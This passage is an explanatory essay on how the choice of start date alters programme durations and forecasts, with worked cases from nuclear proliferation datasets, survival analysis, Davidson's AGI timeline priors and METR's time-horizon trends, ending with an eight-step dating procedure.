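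A third approach identifies separate stages rather than a single start. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) distinguishes between exploring nuclear weapons, launching a programme and acquiring a weapon. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) uses Bleek's data with similar categories. A country is considering nuclear weapons if its leaders are looking into whether to seek them, or are improving its nuclear capabilities without a dedicated programme. It is pursuing them once it has an active programme to acquire them or to be able to build them at short notice. It possesses them when it has a nuclear device it can deliver.

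The start date depends on an order from the top leadership in Jo and Gartzke, a serious commitment in Ecdat, and the existence of a dedicated programme in Bleek. A country can meet one of these conditions years before another.

### How far the durations differ

The table compares the first two rules for five countries. Every duration ends with the country's first nuclear test.

| Country | First test | Start, Jo and Gartzke | Years to test | Start, Ecdat | Years to test |
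|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | January 1942 | 3½ | January 1942 | 3½ |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | February 1943 | 6½ | August 1945 | 4 |
| Britain | October 1952 | October 1941 | 11 | January 1947 | 5¾ |
| China | October 1964 | January 1956 | 8¾ | April 1955 | 9½ |
| India, first authorisation | May 1974 | late 1964 | 9½ | November 1962 | 11½ |
| India, second authorisation | May 1974 | 1972 | about 2 | – | – |

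Neither rule consistently gives the earlier date. Britain was the slowest of the five countries by Jo and Gartzke's first dates but the third fastest by Ecdat's.

The Soviet start dates differ because one marks the decision to begin a weapons programme and the other marks its expansion. The State Defence Committee, which ran the Soviet war effort, resolved to begin the programme in February 1943. Ecdat uses 22 August 1945, about two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, when Stalin appointed Lavrentiy Beria to run the project. Ecdat's documentation says that Soviet work on uranium had received little official attention before Hiroshima. But the 1943 resolution was official, and Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* says that Soviet scientists started working out the physics in the middle of the war. The programme's total length should therefore be measured from 1943. The four years from 1945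 are a better guide to how long the industrial effort took.

Even 6½ years would be too short for a newcomer without the Soviet Union's advantages. Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme, had sent back significant information. Stalin could also direct much of the economy towards the bomb at the expense of civilians.

American forecasters were often unclear about the start date as well. Gordin recounts that the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted in 1946 that another country could have the bomb in five years, which meant 1951. In September 1948 the CIA put the earliest date for a Soviet test at mid-1950, about five years after the American bombs of 1945, and the probable date at mid-1953, about five years after the forecast. Gordin argues that "five years" gradually came to mean five years from whenever someone said it.

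### British and Indian restarts

Britain's 11 years include a period when it had no separate programme. Its government launched a project code-named Tube Alloys in October 1941 and later joined the Manhattan Project. According to Wellerstein, the Manhattan Project had considerable early support from Britain and Canada. After the war, the United States refused to share much of the knowledge gained from the project. In January 1947, the British government decided to build its own bomb.

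If the goal was a bomb that Britain could make by itself, 1947 is the better start date. The wartime work then belongs to a joint programme that reached its goal in July 1945, less than four years after Tube Alloys began. But a newcomer should not expect to match the 5¾ years Britain took from 1947, because Britain's later programme drew on what its scientists had learned during the war.

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, wrote a six-page memorandum on how an atomic bomb might work. *Crucial?*, a study of Britain's part in wartime nuclear weapons research, calls it a "technical blueprint". Counting from the memorandum would bring Britain's total to 12½ years, but that would include time before a programme existed.

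Indian Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri authorised work on a nuclear explosive in late 1964 and died in January 1966. His successor, Indira Gandhi, cancelled the project that year, then authorised another in 1972. The total clock from the first authorisation is 9½ years. The active clock is roughly 3½ years if the time between the cancellation and the second authorisation counts as a pause.

According to Jo and Gartzke, a group of scientists at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre kept developing nuclear explosives from 1967 to 1971 without official approval. Jo and Gartzke count those years as a gap because their rule depends on what leaders approved. Someone measuring how much work India's nuclear test required would include those years, and for that purpose the two-year figure would leave out most of the effort.

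### The end event can matter more than the start

Pakistan's start date is hardly in dispute. Jo and Gartzke date the programme from 1972, when Zulfikar Ali Bhutto told a group of scientists that he wanted a bomb, and so does Ecdat. But Jo and Gartzke treat Pakistan as a nuclear state from 1987, when the scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan strongly hinted that it had the capability, which makes the programme 15 years long. Measured to Pakistan's first test in 1998, it took 26 years.

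Jo and Gartzke count India as a nuclear state from 1988, when it had components ready for quick assembly. They do not count the 1974 explosion as possession because India held back from making weapons afterwards. By their measure, India took about 24 years from its first authorisation.

For Israel, which has never publicly acknowledged having nuclear weapons, both the start and end dates are uncertain. Jo and Gartzke count from 1955 to 1966, when they judge that Israel was ready to assemble the components of a weapon. Ecdat starts in 1949 and treats the Vela incident of September 1979, a suspected nuclear explosion, as the first test, which gives 30½ years instead of 11. Our World in Data avoids relying on tests because a country can have a deliverable weapon without testing it, or test a device it cannot deliver.

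### Countries that never got the bomb

Timing only the countries that succeeded leaves out most of those that showed interest. Bleek counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. Summaries of his paper differ on how many launched a programme. Harvard's Belfer Center gives 17, while the co-publisher's summary and Gudbergsdottir, who announced the paper for Bleek's institute, give 16.

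| Stage reached | Countries | Share that acquired weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Explored a programme | 31 | 32% |
| Launched a programme | 16 or 17 | 59% to 63% |
| Acquired deliverable weapons | 10 | 100% |

The one-country discrepancy barely changes the result. About a third of the countries that explored nuclear weapons had acquired them, compared with about three-fifths of those that launched a programme. A forecaster looking at a country that is only exploring should start with the lower figure. Neither figure is a final success rate, because a country that has not yet acquired weapons may still do so.

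A list of current nuclear powers can even leave out a programme that succeeded. Ecdat covers the nine countries that had nuclear weapons in April 2019, so it omits South Africa, which built its first weapon in 1979 and later dismantled its arsenal.

### Counting programmes that have not finished

A programme that is still running also provides information. If it has lasted 12 years without reaching its goal, its full duration must be longer than 12 years, although nobody knows how much longer. Statisticians call this a censored case.

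In an invented example of five programmes, three finish after 4, 6 and 10 years, one is abandoned after 5 years, and one is still running after 12. The median for the three that finished is 6 years, but this excludes the abandoned programme and the one still running.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, keeps each unfinished case in the calculation for as long as someone observed it. When a programme finishes, the analyst works out what share of those still under way did not finish then, and multiplies these shares together. At year 4, one of five finishes, which leaves 80% unfinished. The abandoned programme drops out at year 5. One of the remaining three finishes at year 6 and one of the remaining two at year 10, so the estimated share still unfinished is

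$$\frac{4}{5}\times\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{2}\approx 27\%.$$

After year 6 it was still 53%. It first falls below half at year 10, so the Kaplan–Meier median is 10 years.

This calculation treats the abandoned programme as if observers had lost sight of it. It assumes the programme would have had the same chance of finishing as those still going, which is doubtful because organisations tend to abandon projects that are going badly. The alternative is to treat abandonment as a competing outcome, an event that prevents the programme from reaching its goal. Three of the five programmes have finished by year 10, so this method gives 60%. The Kaplan–Meier figure is 73% because it estimates how many would have finished if nobody had given up. Someone about to start a programme usually needs the 60% figure, since their programme might be abandoned too.

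The same methods can be applied to real programmes using the chart in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, by the political scientist Jacques Hymans. The chart lists 17 countries that decided to pursue the bomb, with dates adapted from an earlier data set by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way. For successful programmes, Hymans generally counts the time to the first successful test, or to working weapons if the country did not test.

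| Outcome | Years from the start |
|---|---|
| Succeeded | United States 3, Soviet Union 4, South Africa 5, Britain 6, France 6, China 9, India 10, Israel 15, Pakistan 18, North Korea 29 |
| Abandoned | Syria 6, South Korea 8, Iraq 9, Brazil 12, Yugoslavia 13, Libya 33 |
| Uncertain when Hymans wrote | Iran 26 |

The ten programmes that succeeded took a median of 7.5 years. The Kaplan–Meier median for all 17 programmes is 15 years. When abandonment is treated as a competing outcome, seven of the 17 (41%) had succeeded by year 10. A government that planned around the 7.5-year figure would be assuming its programme would succeed.

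Censoring also affects forecasts that need no start dates. Wikiversity's *Forecasting nuclear proliferation* models the gaps between one country's first nuclear test and the next country's. The eight gaps between the American test in 1945 and North Korea's in 2006 averaged 7.7 years. At the time of writing, in April 2020, another 13½ years had passed without a new country testing. In the simplest model, where the chance of a new test stays constant, the estimated average gap is the total time divided by the number of completed gaps. Adding the unfinished gap to the total time raises the estimate to 9.3 years. The model helps to forecast when another country will test, but not how long its programme will take.

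### Testing a finding with other start dates

Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complain that researchers rarely do enough to check their findings against alternative start and end dates. One finding worth checking this way comes from Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*. All seven nuclear weapons projects launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average, but only three of the ten launched since then succeeded, and those took about 17 years. He blames this decline mainly on political leaders who mismanaged their scientists.

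Jo and Gartzke's list of 21 countries provides a check. It includes Germany, Japan, Sweden, Taiwan, Argentina and Romania, which are not on Hymans's list, but leaves out Libya and Syria. The next table uses Jo and Gartzke's start dates with Hymans's end dates for the ten successes. If a country stopped and restarted, the duration runs from its first attempt.

| Measure | Hymans's 17 countries | Jo and Gartzke's 21 countries |
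|---|---|---|
| Median of the successes | 7.5 years | 9 years |
| Kaplan–Meier median | 15 years | 18 years |
| Succeeded within 10 years | 41% | 29% |
| Success rate, began before 1970 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 12 |
| Success rate, began in 1970 or later | 3 of 10 | 3 of 9 |
| Average time of earlier successes | about 7 years | about 9 years |
| Average time of later successes | about 17 years | about 18 years |

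The slowdown among successful programmes still appears when the dates are changed, although it depends on only three later successes. The fall in the success rate is much less certain. If the period made no difference, a fall at least as large as the one in Jo and Gartzke's list would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. For Hymans's list, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

Most of the change comes from which countries count as having begun, not from different dates for the countries on both lists. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans counts only countries whose top political leaders clearly committed to producing the bomb, and excludes "tentative explorations or diplomatic feints". He says the general patterns persist under other codings. That seems right for the durations, but the early success rate is perfect only if several efforts are left out, including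 Sweden's, which Jo and Gartzke date from 1946 to 1969. When those efforts are counted, the early rate is only seven out of ten, even after excluding Germany and Japan as special cases because they lost the war.

Some findings depend much less on how researchers date programmes. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* examines how well American intelligence assessments from 1957 to 1966 predicted which countries would seek nuclear weapons. About 78% of the predictions were correct when checked against Singh and Way's data, and 75% when checked against Bleek's. With both datasets, the assessments improved greatly after 1958. Most predictions covered a ten-year period, so moving a start date by a year or two usually didn't change whether a prediction was right.

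### Start dates that only survivors reach

A start rule can also distort the results by admitting only programmes that have already got past the early dangers. Medical researchers have studied this problem closely. When they use patient records to imitate a randomised trial, a method called target trial emulation, they try to start counting at the moment when the patient both becomes eligible and is assigned to a treatment, which they call time zero.

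Suppose a researcher compares people who received a heart transplant with people who did not, and counts everyone's survival from the day they joined the waiting list. The transplant patients must have survived until a donor heart became available, since anyone who died earlier is in the other group. The transplant would therefore seem to lengthen life even if it had no effect. This error is called immortal time bias because nobody in the transplant group could have died during the wait.

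The same thing can happen with technology programmes. Suppose ten countries authorise weapons programmes in the same year. Four give up before building a reactor. The other six each complete a reactor at year 3. Three of those countries get the bomb at year 8, and the other three eventually give up.

| Programmes included | Counting begins | Share that succeed | Years to success |
|---|---|---|---|
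| All ten | Authorisation | 30% | 8 |
| The six that built a reactor | Authorisation | 50% | 8 |
| The six that built a reactor | Completion of the reactor | 50% | 5 |

The second row contains immortal time, because a programme had to last three years to be included. The third row does not, because its programmes become eligible when the counting begins. It fairly measures what happens after a country has built a reactor, but it would badly mislead a government about to authorise a programme. That programme would have a 30% chance of success and would need eight years.

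Jo and Gartzke's treatment of Egypt comes close to this problem. They record no weapons programme for Egypt because it failed to acquire the large reactors needed to produce plutonium, so its ambitions "never materialized". But a programme can fail because it never gets a reactor. If Egypt's leaders had already authorised a weapon, leaving Egypt out would make the remaining programmes look more successful.

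Yugoslavia is a clearer case. Hymans says that President Tito ordered a nuclear weapons project in 1974, which meets Singh and Way's test for pursuing the bomb, but they classed it as exploration, apparently because it failed. Using the outcome to decide whether a programme began removes failures from the data before anyone calculates a success rate. The last-restart clock does this most completely, because it counts only attempts that succeeded.

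The remedy is to decide whether a programme counts using only facts that were true at its start date, even if historians learn them much later. Historians can do this for Yugoslavia because they know about Tito's order. It is harder when outsiders notice a programme only after construction has begun. Jo and Gartzke date the start of North Korea's programme to 1982, when South Korean intelligence first reported construction at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site. A similar programme that collapsed before construction might never have appeared on any list.

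An analyst can keep the original start date of a programme discovered late but include it in the calculation only from the year of discovery. A programme that outsiders found in its fifth year would then be compared with others that had lasted five years, and would not count as evidence that programmes usually survive the first four. This approach may leave little information about some programmes. For example, Hymans dates Syria's project from 2001, but it became known only in 2007, the year Israel bombed the suspected reactor and the project apparently ended.

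## What the start date does to a forecast

Start dates affect forecasts even when nobody has reached the goal yet. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive, using little more than how long people had been trying to build it. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. The forecast is now mainly of historical interest, but its start date is an explicit input, so anyone can change it while keeping everything else the same.

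### Laplace's rule and Davidson's four inputs

Davidson began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first attempt, all values of that chance from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After $n$ failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is then $1/(n+2)$. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and calculating the share of successes gives the same answer.

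Researchers usually date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year since then counts as an attempt, 64 attempts had failed by the end of 2020, and the chance of success in 2021 was 1 in 66.

The rule is far too optimistic at the beginning. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that, by Laplace's rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten. Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose four inputs:

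- the first-trial probability, which is the chance that the first attempt succeeds
- the number of virtual successes, meaning the imaginary successes in the record, which controls how much each failure lowers the estimate
- the regime start-time, before which the failure to build AGI is little evidence about the chance of building it later
- the trial definition, which fixes what counts as one attempt, such as a year of research

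Suppose the chance of success on the first trial is $1/N$ and the forecaster uses $v$ virtual successes. After $n$ failures, the chance of success on the next trial is $1/(N + n/v)$. If $N$ is 100, a hundred failures lower the chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, the number Davidson mostly used, but only to 1 in 110 with ten. A forecaster who is more confident in the first estimate should therefore use more virtual successes.

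With one virtual success, the chance that the next year fails is $1 - 1/(N+n)$, or $(N+n-1)/(N+n)$. Each further failure adds one to both the top and the bottom of this fraction. The chance that all of the next $m$ years fail is the product

$$\frac{N+n-1}{N+n}\times\frac{N+n}{N+n+1}\times\cdots\times\frac{N+n+m-2}{N+n+m-1}=\frac{N+n-1}{N+n+m-1},$$

because each bottom cancels the next top. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success within $m$ more years:

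$$\frac{m}{N+n+m-1}.$$

### Moving the start from 1956 to 2000

Davidson asked how likely AGI was by 2036, which was 16 years away at the end of 2020. Apart from 1956, he considered 2000, roughly when an amount of computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. His formula gives these chances:

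| First-trial probability | Start in 1650 | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 4.1% | 20% | 43% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.3% | 8.9% | 11.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 more than doubles the forecast under Laplace's rule, but raises it by only about an eighth if the first-trial probability is 1 in 300. The formula's denominator is $N + n$, so removing 44 failed years reduces it from 81 to 37 under Laplace's rule, but only from 379 to 335 when $N = 300$. A forecaster who begins with $N = 300$ already doubts that AGI will come soon, mainly for reasons other than the failed years, so the start date affects their forecast less.

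Davidson used $N = 300$ as his central value and favoured values between 100 and 1,000, based partly on reference classes. One of these was a list of 11 successful scientific and technological efforts that took a median of 75 years. Those efforts have start dates too, so this input can change even if the start date for AGI stays at 1956. With one virtual success, a median of 75 years corresponds to $N = 76$ and a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. If earlier start dates doubled the median to 150 years, as they roughly did for the median energy technology in Bento and Wilson's data, the chance would fall to 7%. Davidson did not use the 75 years directly because the list contains only successes.

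A late start date also has an advantage if a forecaster compares start dates by how well they fit the record. Davidson recommends giving weight to several versions of the model, then moving weight away from versions that more strongly expected AGI by 2020. With $N = 100$, the chance of reaching the end of 2020 without AGI was 61% counting from 1956 and 83% counting from 2000. A forecaster who first gave the two dates equal weight should now give 58% to 2000. This shift is fair if there was a good reason, independent of the failures, to think AGI was out of reach before 2000. If someone picks 2000 only because the earlier efforts failed, that date gains weight because the calculation leaves those failures out.

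### Counting research and computing instead of years

Far fewer people worked on AI in 1960 than in 2020, so Davidson tried two other definitions of a trial. In one, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done. In the other, it is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing anyone has used to develop a single AI system.

| What counts as an attempt | High-end chance by 2036, start in 1956 | High-end chance by 2036, start in 2000 |
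|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research in total | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing in the largest project | 22% | 28% |

The formula shows why the start date matters so much when attempts are increases in research. Davidson's high-end case has total research growing at 16% a year, or about 15 attempts a year. By 2020, that makes about 955 failed attempts since 1956 but only 298 since 2000, with about 239 more to come by 2036. To convert his first-trial probability of 1 in 100 per year, he assumed that research in a typical field grows at 4.3% a year. This gives about 1 in 420 per attempt. The chance of success is therefore

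$$\frac{239}{420+955+238}\approx 15\%\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{239}{420+298+238}\approx 25\%.$$

A later start removes 657 failures instead of 44, while $N$ is only about four times as large as before.

For computing, Davidson also considered starting at a technical threshold rather than a year. He supposed that developers would have to run an AGI for at least two weeks to find its faults, and that it would need at least as much computing power as a human brain. On his colleague's estimate of the brain's power, a two-week run would take about $10^{21}$ operations. AGI would have had no chance until someone used that much computing on a single system, so earlier failures would not count. Such a threshold is harder to choose for convenience than a year, although the estimate of the brain's power is very uncertain.

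### What if there was no first attempt?

AGI arguably had no clear first attempt. The Dartmouth workshop founded a field of research, but nobody there had a detailed plan for AGI that then failed in 1957. People had also tried to automate work long before computers existed. Davidson considers the argument that the start date should therefore be 5000 BC. Taken literally, that date puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 0.2%, almost regardless of the first-trial probability.

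Davidson replies that a year in ancient times should count for much less than a modern one because technology advanced so slowly then. He tried weighting each year by world population, by economic growth or by technological progress in leading countries. With these weightings, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 count as 139 to 220 modern years. The forecast falls from 4.2% to about 3% if the first-trial probability is 1 in 300, and from 8.9% to between 4% and 5% if it is 1 in 100.

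This is a good answer to the argument for 5000 BC, since the exact date hardly matters if the earliest years count for almost nothing. It is less convincing as a way to measure effort, because economic growth in the nineteenth century came mostly from work that had nothing to do with AGI. Even a reduced count includes some of that unrelated work as effort towards AGI.

Another response is to do without separate attempts. Laplace's rule changes its answer when the attempts are shorter. Starting from nothing, it gives an 83% chance of success within ten years if an attempt lasts two years, 91% if it lasts one year and 99% if it lasts a month. But suppose the search has already gone on for $T$ years, and each year contains $k$ attempts. The chance of success within another $t$ years is $kt/(kT+kt+1)$. As $k$ grows, this approaches

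$$\frac{t}{T+t},$$

which does not depend on how anyone divides up the time.

This time-invariant version gives 20% for 2036 with a 1956 start and 44% with a 2000 start, almost the same as Laplace's rule with yearly attempts. It no longer needs a first attempt, but it still needs a date from which to count $T$. It also breaks down at that date, when $T$ is zero and the formula gives a 100% chance of success within any period, however short.

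### Gott's rule

Setting the time-invariant formula equal to one half gives $t = T$, so the median remaining time equals the time already spent. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same rule in 1993 by a different argument. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in something's total lifetime, there is a 50% chance that it falls in the first half, when more time remains than has passed.

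Gott first tried his rule on the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. The rule gave it a 50% chance of lasting more than eight more years, and it fell 20 years later. The wall's start date was well known, but when the rule is applied to AGI, uncertainty about when the work began makes the forecast uncertain too. At the end of 2020, the median arrival date would have been 2084 counting from 1956, or 2040 counting from 2000.

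Doubling the assumed age always doubles Gott's forecast. In Davidson's model, the median remaining time is $N + n - 1$ years, where $n$ is the number of failed years. With $N = 300$, doubling $n$ from 64 to 128 raises the median from 363 years to 427, an increase of 18%.

Gott's rule is especially sensitive to restarts. If an organisation spends ten years on failed attempts and then starts again, a count from the restart gives a median of one more year when the new attempt is a year old. Davidson criticises this kind of reasoning with the example of a building that has stood for a month. Nobody should expect it to come down after another month, because most buildings last far longer. Gott's argument also assumes that the present is an ordinary moment in the lifetime of whatever is being measured, but people are more likely to ask when AGI will arrive while the field is making unusual progress.

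### The forecast from late 2026

AI systems still fall short of Davidson's definition of AGI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recently asked some of them to design new evaluations. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

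If 2026 ends without AGI, six more failures go into Davidson's formula and only ten years remain until 2036. The next table includes a 2020 start date for readers who think the large language models of that time began a new era.

| Start | $N = 2$ | $N = 100$ | $N = 300$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 12% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 2000 | 27% | 7.4% | 3.0% |
| 2020 | 59% | 8.7% | 3.2% |

Counting from 1956 with $N = 300$, the forecast has fallen from 4.2% to 2.6%. Davidson's overall estimate, which combined all three trial definitions, was 8% in 2021. He calculated that it would also fall, to 4.6%, if there was still no AGI by 2025.

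The direct evidence suggests the opposite. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in November that if the current acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation implies AI far beyond human ability within a year (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Davidson's formula counts only the years that have passed without AGI, so it treats a year of rapid progress the same as a year of none. He acknowledged this weakness and meant the result as a starting point to be revised using evidence about how close AGI is.

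Changing the start date is a poor way to account for a belief that recent methods are much more promising than earlier ones. With $N = 300$, even a start in 2020 gives a forecast of only 3.2%. Someone who believes this should also raise the first-trial probability, or use a forecast based on measured progress.

### The first point on a trend line

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is how long a skilled person takes, and most of the tasks are in software. METR plots each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The release date of the oldest model in the fit serves as the start date.

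METR first estimated, in March 2025, that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and reported doubling times for three periods. The last column below is a new calculation of when models would reach a horizon of 167 hours, a working month. It starts from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, and applies the doubling times from the enlarged set.

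| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

The forecasts are almost a year and a half apart, although they differ only in which older models the fit includes. For the 2019 row, METR kept its old estimates for three early models because it had not tested those models on the new tasks.

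Part of the change in doubling time between the two sets of tasks comes from revised estimates for the early models. METR lowered its estimate for the first version of GPT-4, released in March 2023, from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and raised its estimate for Opus 4.5 from 289 minutes to 320. A line through just those two models has a doubling time of 5.6 months with the old estimates and 5.0 with the new ones. Changing only the GPT-4 estimate shortens the doubling time to 5.1 months, so most of the apparent speed-up comes from the lower starting point.

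A trend fitted to a long record is less sensitive to the first value. According to a note for METR by one of the original estimate's main authors, it hardly matters whether GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds, because the slope is much the same. The drawback of starting in 2019 is that a long fit is slow to reflect a recent change.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes choosing between the two rates. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she forecast 24 because the recent rate might have been faster. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, and she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

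By May, METR's tasks were becoming too short for the best models, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that they could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results. According to Newsroom America, the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Joining the new results to the old ones calls for caution, because changing the tasks can by itself alter the doubling time, as it did in January.

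### Has the trend changed, or only the window?

A writer can make AGI look closer or more distant by choosing between doubling times of 89 and 196 days, both of which are correct for the models they cover. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, wrote that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months. That matches the rate since 2023, but METR first announced seven months. A reader who remembered the earlier figure might think that progress had sped up between the two reports, when much of the difference comes from the starting year.

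An analyst who tries several periods is more likely to find a fast one by luck. Suppose an analyst examines four separate periods, each with a 5% chance of looking unusually fast when nothing has changed. The chance that at least one looks unusually fast is about 19%. If the periods overlap, the chance is lower, but usually still above 5%.

METR's 95% intervals help show whether the doubling time since 2023 differs from the long-run figure of 196 days. On the original tasks, the interval was 129 to 211 days, which includes the long-run figure. On the enlarged set, it was 107 to 161 days, which does not. METR gave no interval for the doubling time since 2024, where one would be most useful because that estimate rests on the fewest models.

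A better test is whether the faster rate holds for models released after someone has picked the window. A chart by Poleg, based on METR's results up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, almost the same as METR's figure in January. Over the same months, the doubling time measured from 2019 fell from 196 days to 188. A real speed-up would produce this pattern, because new models would keep moving the long-run average towards the recent rate.

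The tasks could still exaggerate the change. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each task is for AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard as those taking 30. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so a fit that starts with GPT-4 includes the range where horizons are easier to raise.

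Growth beyond that period has also been fast. On the enlarged set, the best estimates rise from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 113 days. But the low end of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 is 170 minutes, which would make the doubling time six months.

Errors in measuring how long people take on tasks are probably too small to explain the difference in doubling time between windows. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and other uncertainty in task length, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. He could not test what would happen if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. The data are weakest for the longest tasks, since METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or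 more.

Reasoning models could plausibly have sped up AI progress. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024, and developers have since spent much more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and this kind of training works well. It found no acceleration on another benchmark, but that benchmark had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change reliably. If reasoning models caused the acceleration, a start date of January 2024 is several months too early.

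A real change in the growth rate may still be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computing. Poleg's chart shows no sign of a slowdown up to April 2026.

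The trend may also be a curve, with no single date at which it changed. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to the results and found that they matched the existing data equally well but gave different forecasts. For tasks that would take a person 125 years, a straight line on the logarithmic scale gave a date between June 2031 and October 2033, while an upward curve gave one between July 2028 and March 2032. If growth is speeding up steadily, every later window will show a faster rate without marking the start of a new trend.

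Claims of acceleration need to state the comparison period. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Progress in that period was already fast compared with METR's long-run trend, so recent progress would probably look even faster against a longer record. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the evidence.

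Anthropic described its comparison period in advance. According to Cotra, the company's July 2026 safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to AI research. People can disagree about which months meet that description, but the rule prevents the company from choosing an unusually slow period to make its progress look faster, or one already sped up by AI to make it look slower.

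## A procedure for choosing a start date

The same precaution works for start dates, as part of a procedure with eight steps.

1. State the question the duration has to answer, because a duration for the technology, for one organisation or for a newcomer needs its own start date.
2. Fix the end event and its date. Otherwise an analyst can change the duration without touching the start, as Waymo's several possible end events show.
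3. Write the start rule before computing any durations. The rule should name a kind of event, such as an organisation first assigning people to the goal, and say what evidence will settle the date. An analyst who has already seen the durations can easily find reasons to prefer the date that suits the argument.
4. Apply the rule to every programme in the comparison, including those that failed or are still running. Otherwise some of the differences between programmes will come from the dating, and success will look quicker and more likely than it was.
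5. Record predecessors, suppliers and restarts separately, each with its own dates. Readers can then add or subtract the inherited years themselves, using the repeat-or-buy rule and the tests of continuity, which they cannot do with a single total.
6. Keep the original start date if new evidence or a change of goal justifies another one. As with a rebaselined project, readers need both dates to see how far the measurement has moved.
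7. Have a second person date the cases independently, using the same rule. Their disagreements show where the rule is unclear.
8. Report the result under every defensible start date, and say which one was the main choice in step 3. Readers can then see whether the conclusion depends on it.

### Writing the rule in advance

Step 3 is a form of preregistration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan for their analysis before they see the data. This is a safeguard even when researchers are honest, because their choice of analysis can change the conclusion. Cassee and Feldt (2025), in *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, cite an experiment in which 29 teams received the same data and question but reached conflicting conclusions because they analysed the data in different ways.

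Preregistration shows that a researcher did not choose a method after seeing its result, but the method may still be arbitrary. Steegen et al. (2016) make this point about psychology experiments, and it applies equally to start dates. If an analyst registers 1985 as the start of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, readers still don't know what result a 1989 start would have given. The procedure therefore also needs step 8.

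Most analysts already know roughly how long the famous historical programmes took, so registering a rule for Deep Blue today would prove very little. It is better to draft the rule on a few well-known cases, finalise it, and then apply it to cases the analyst has not yet looked up. The analyst can also have someone else choose the start date from a chronology that omits the end event, so that they cannot work out the duration.

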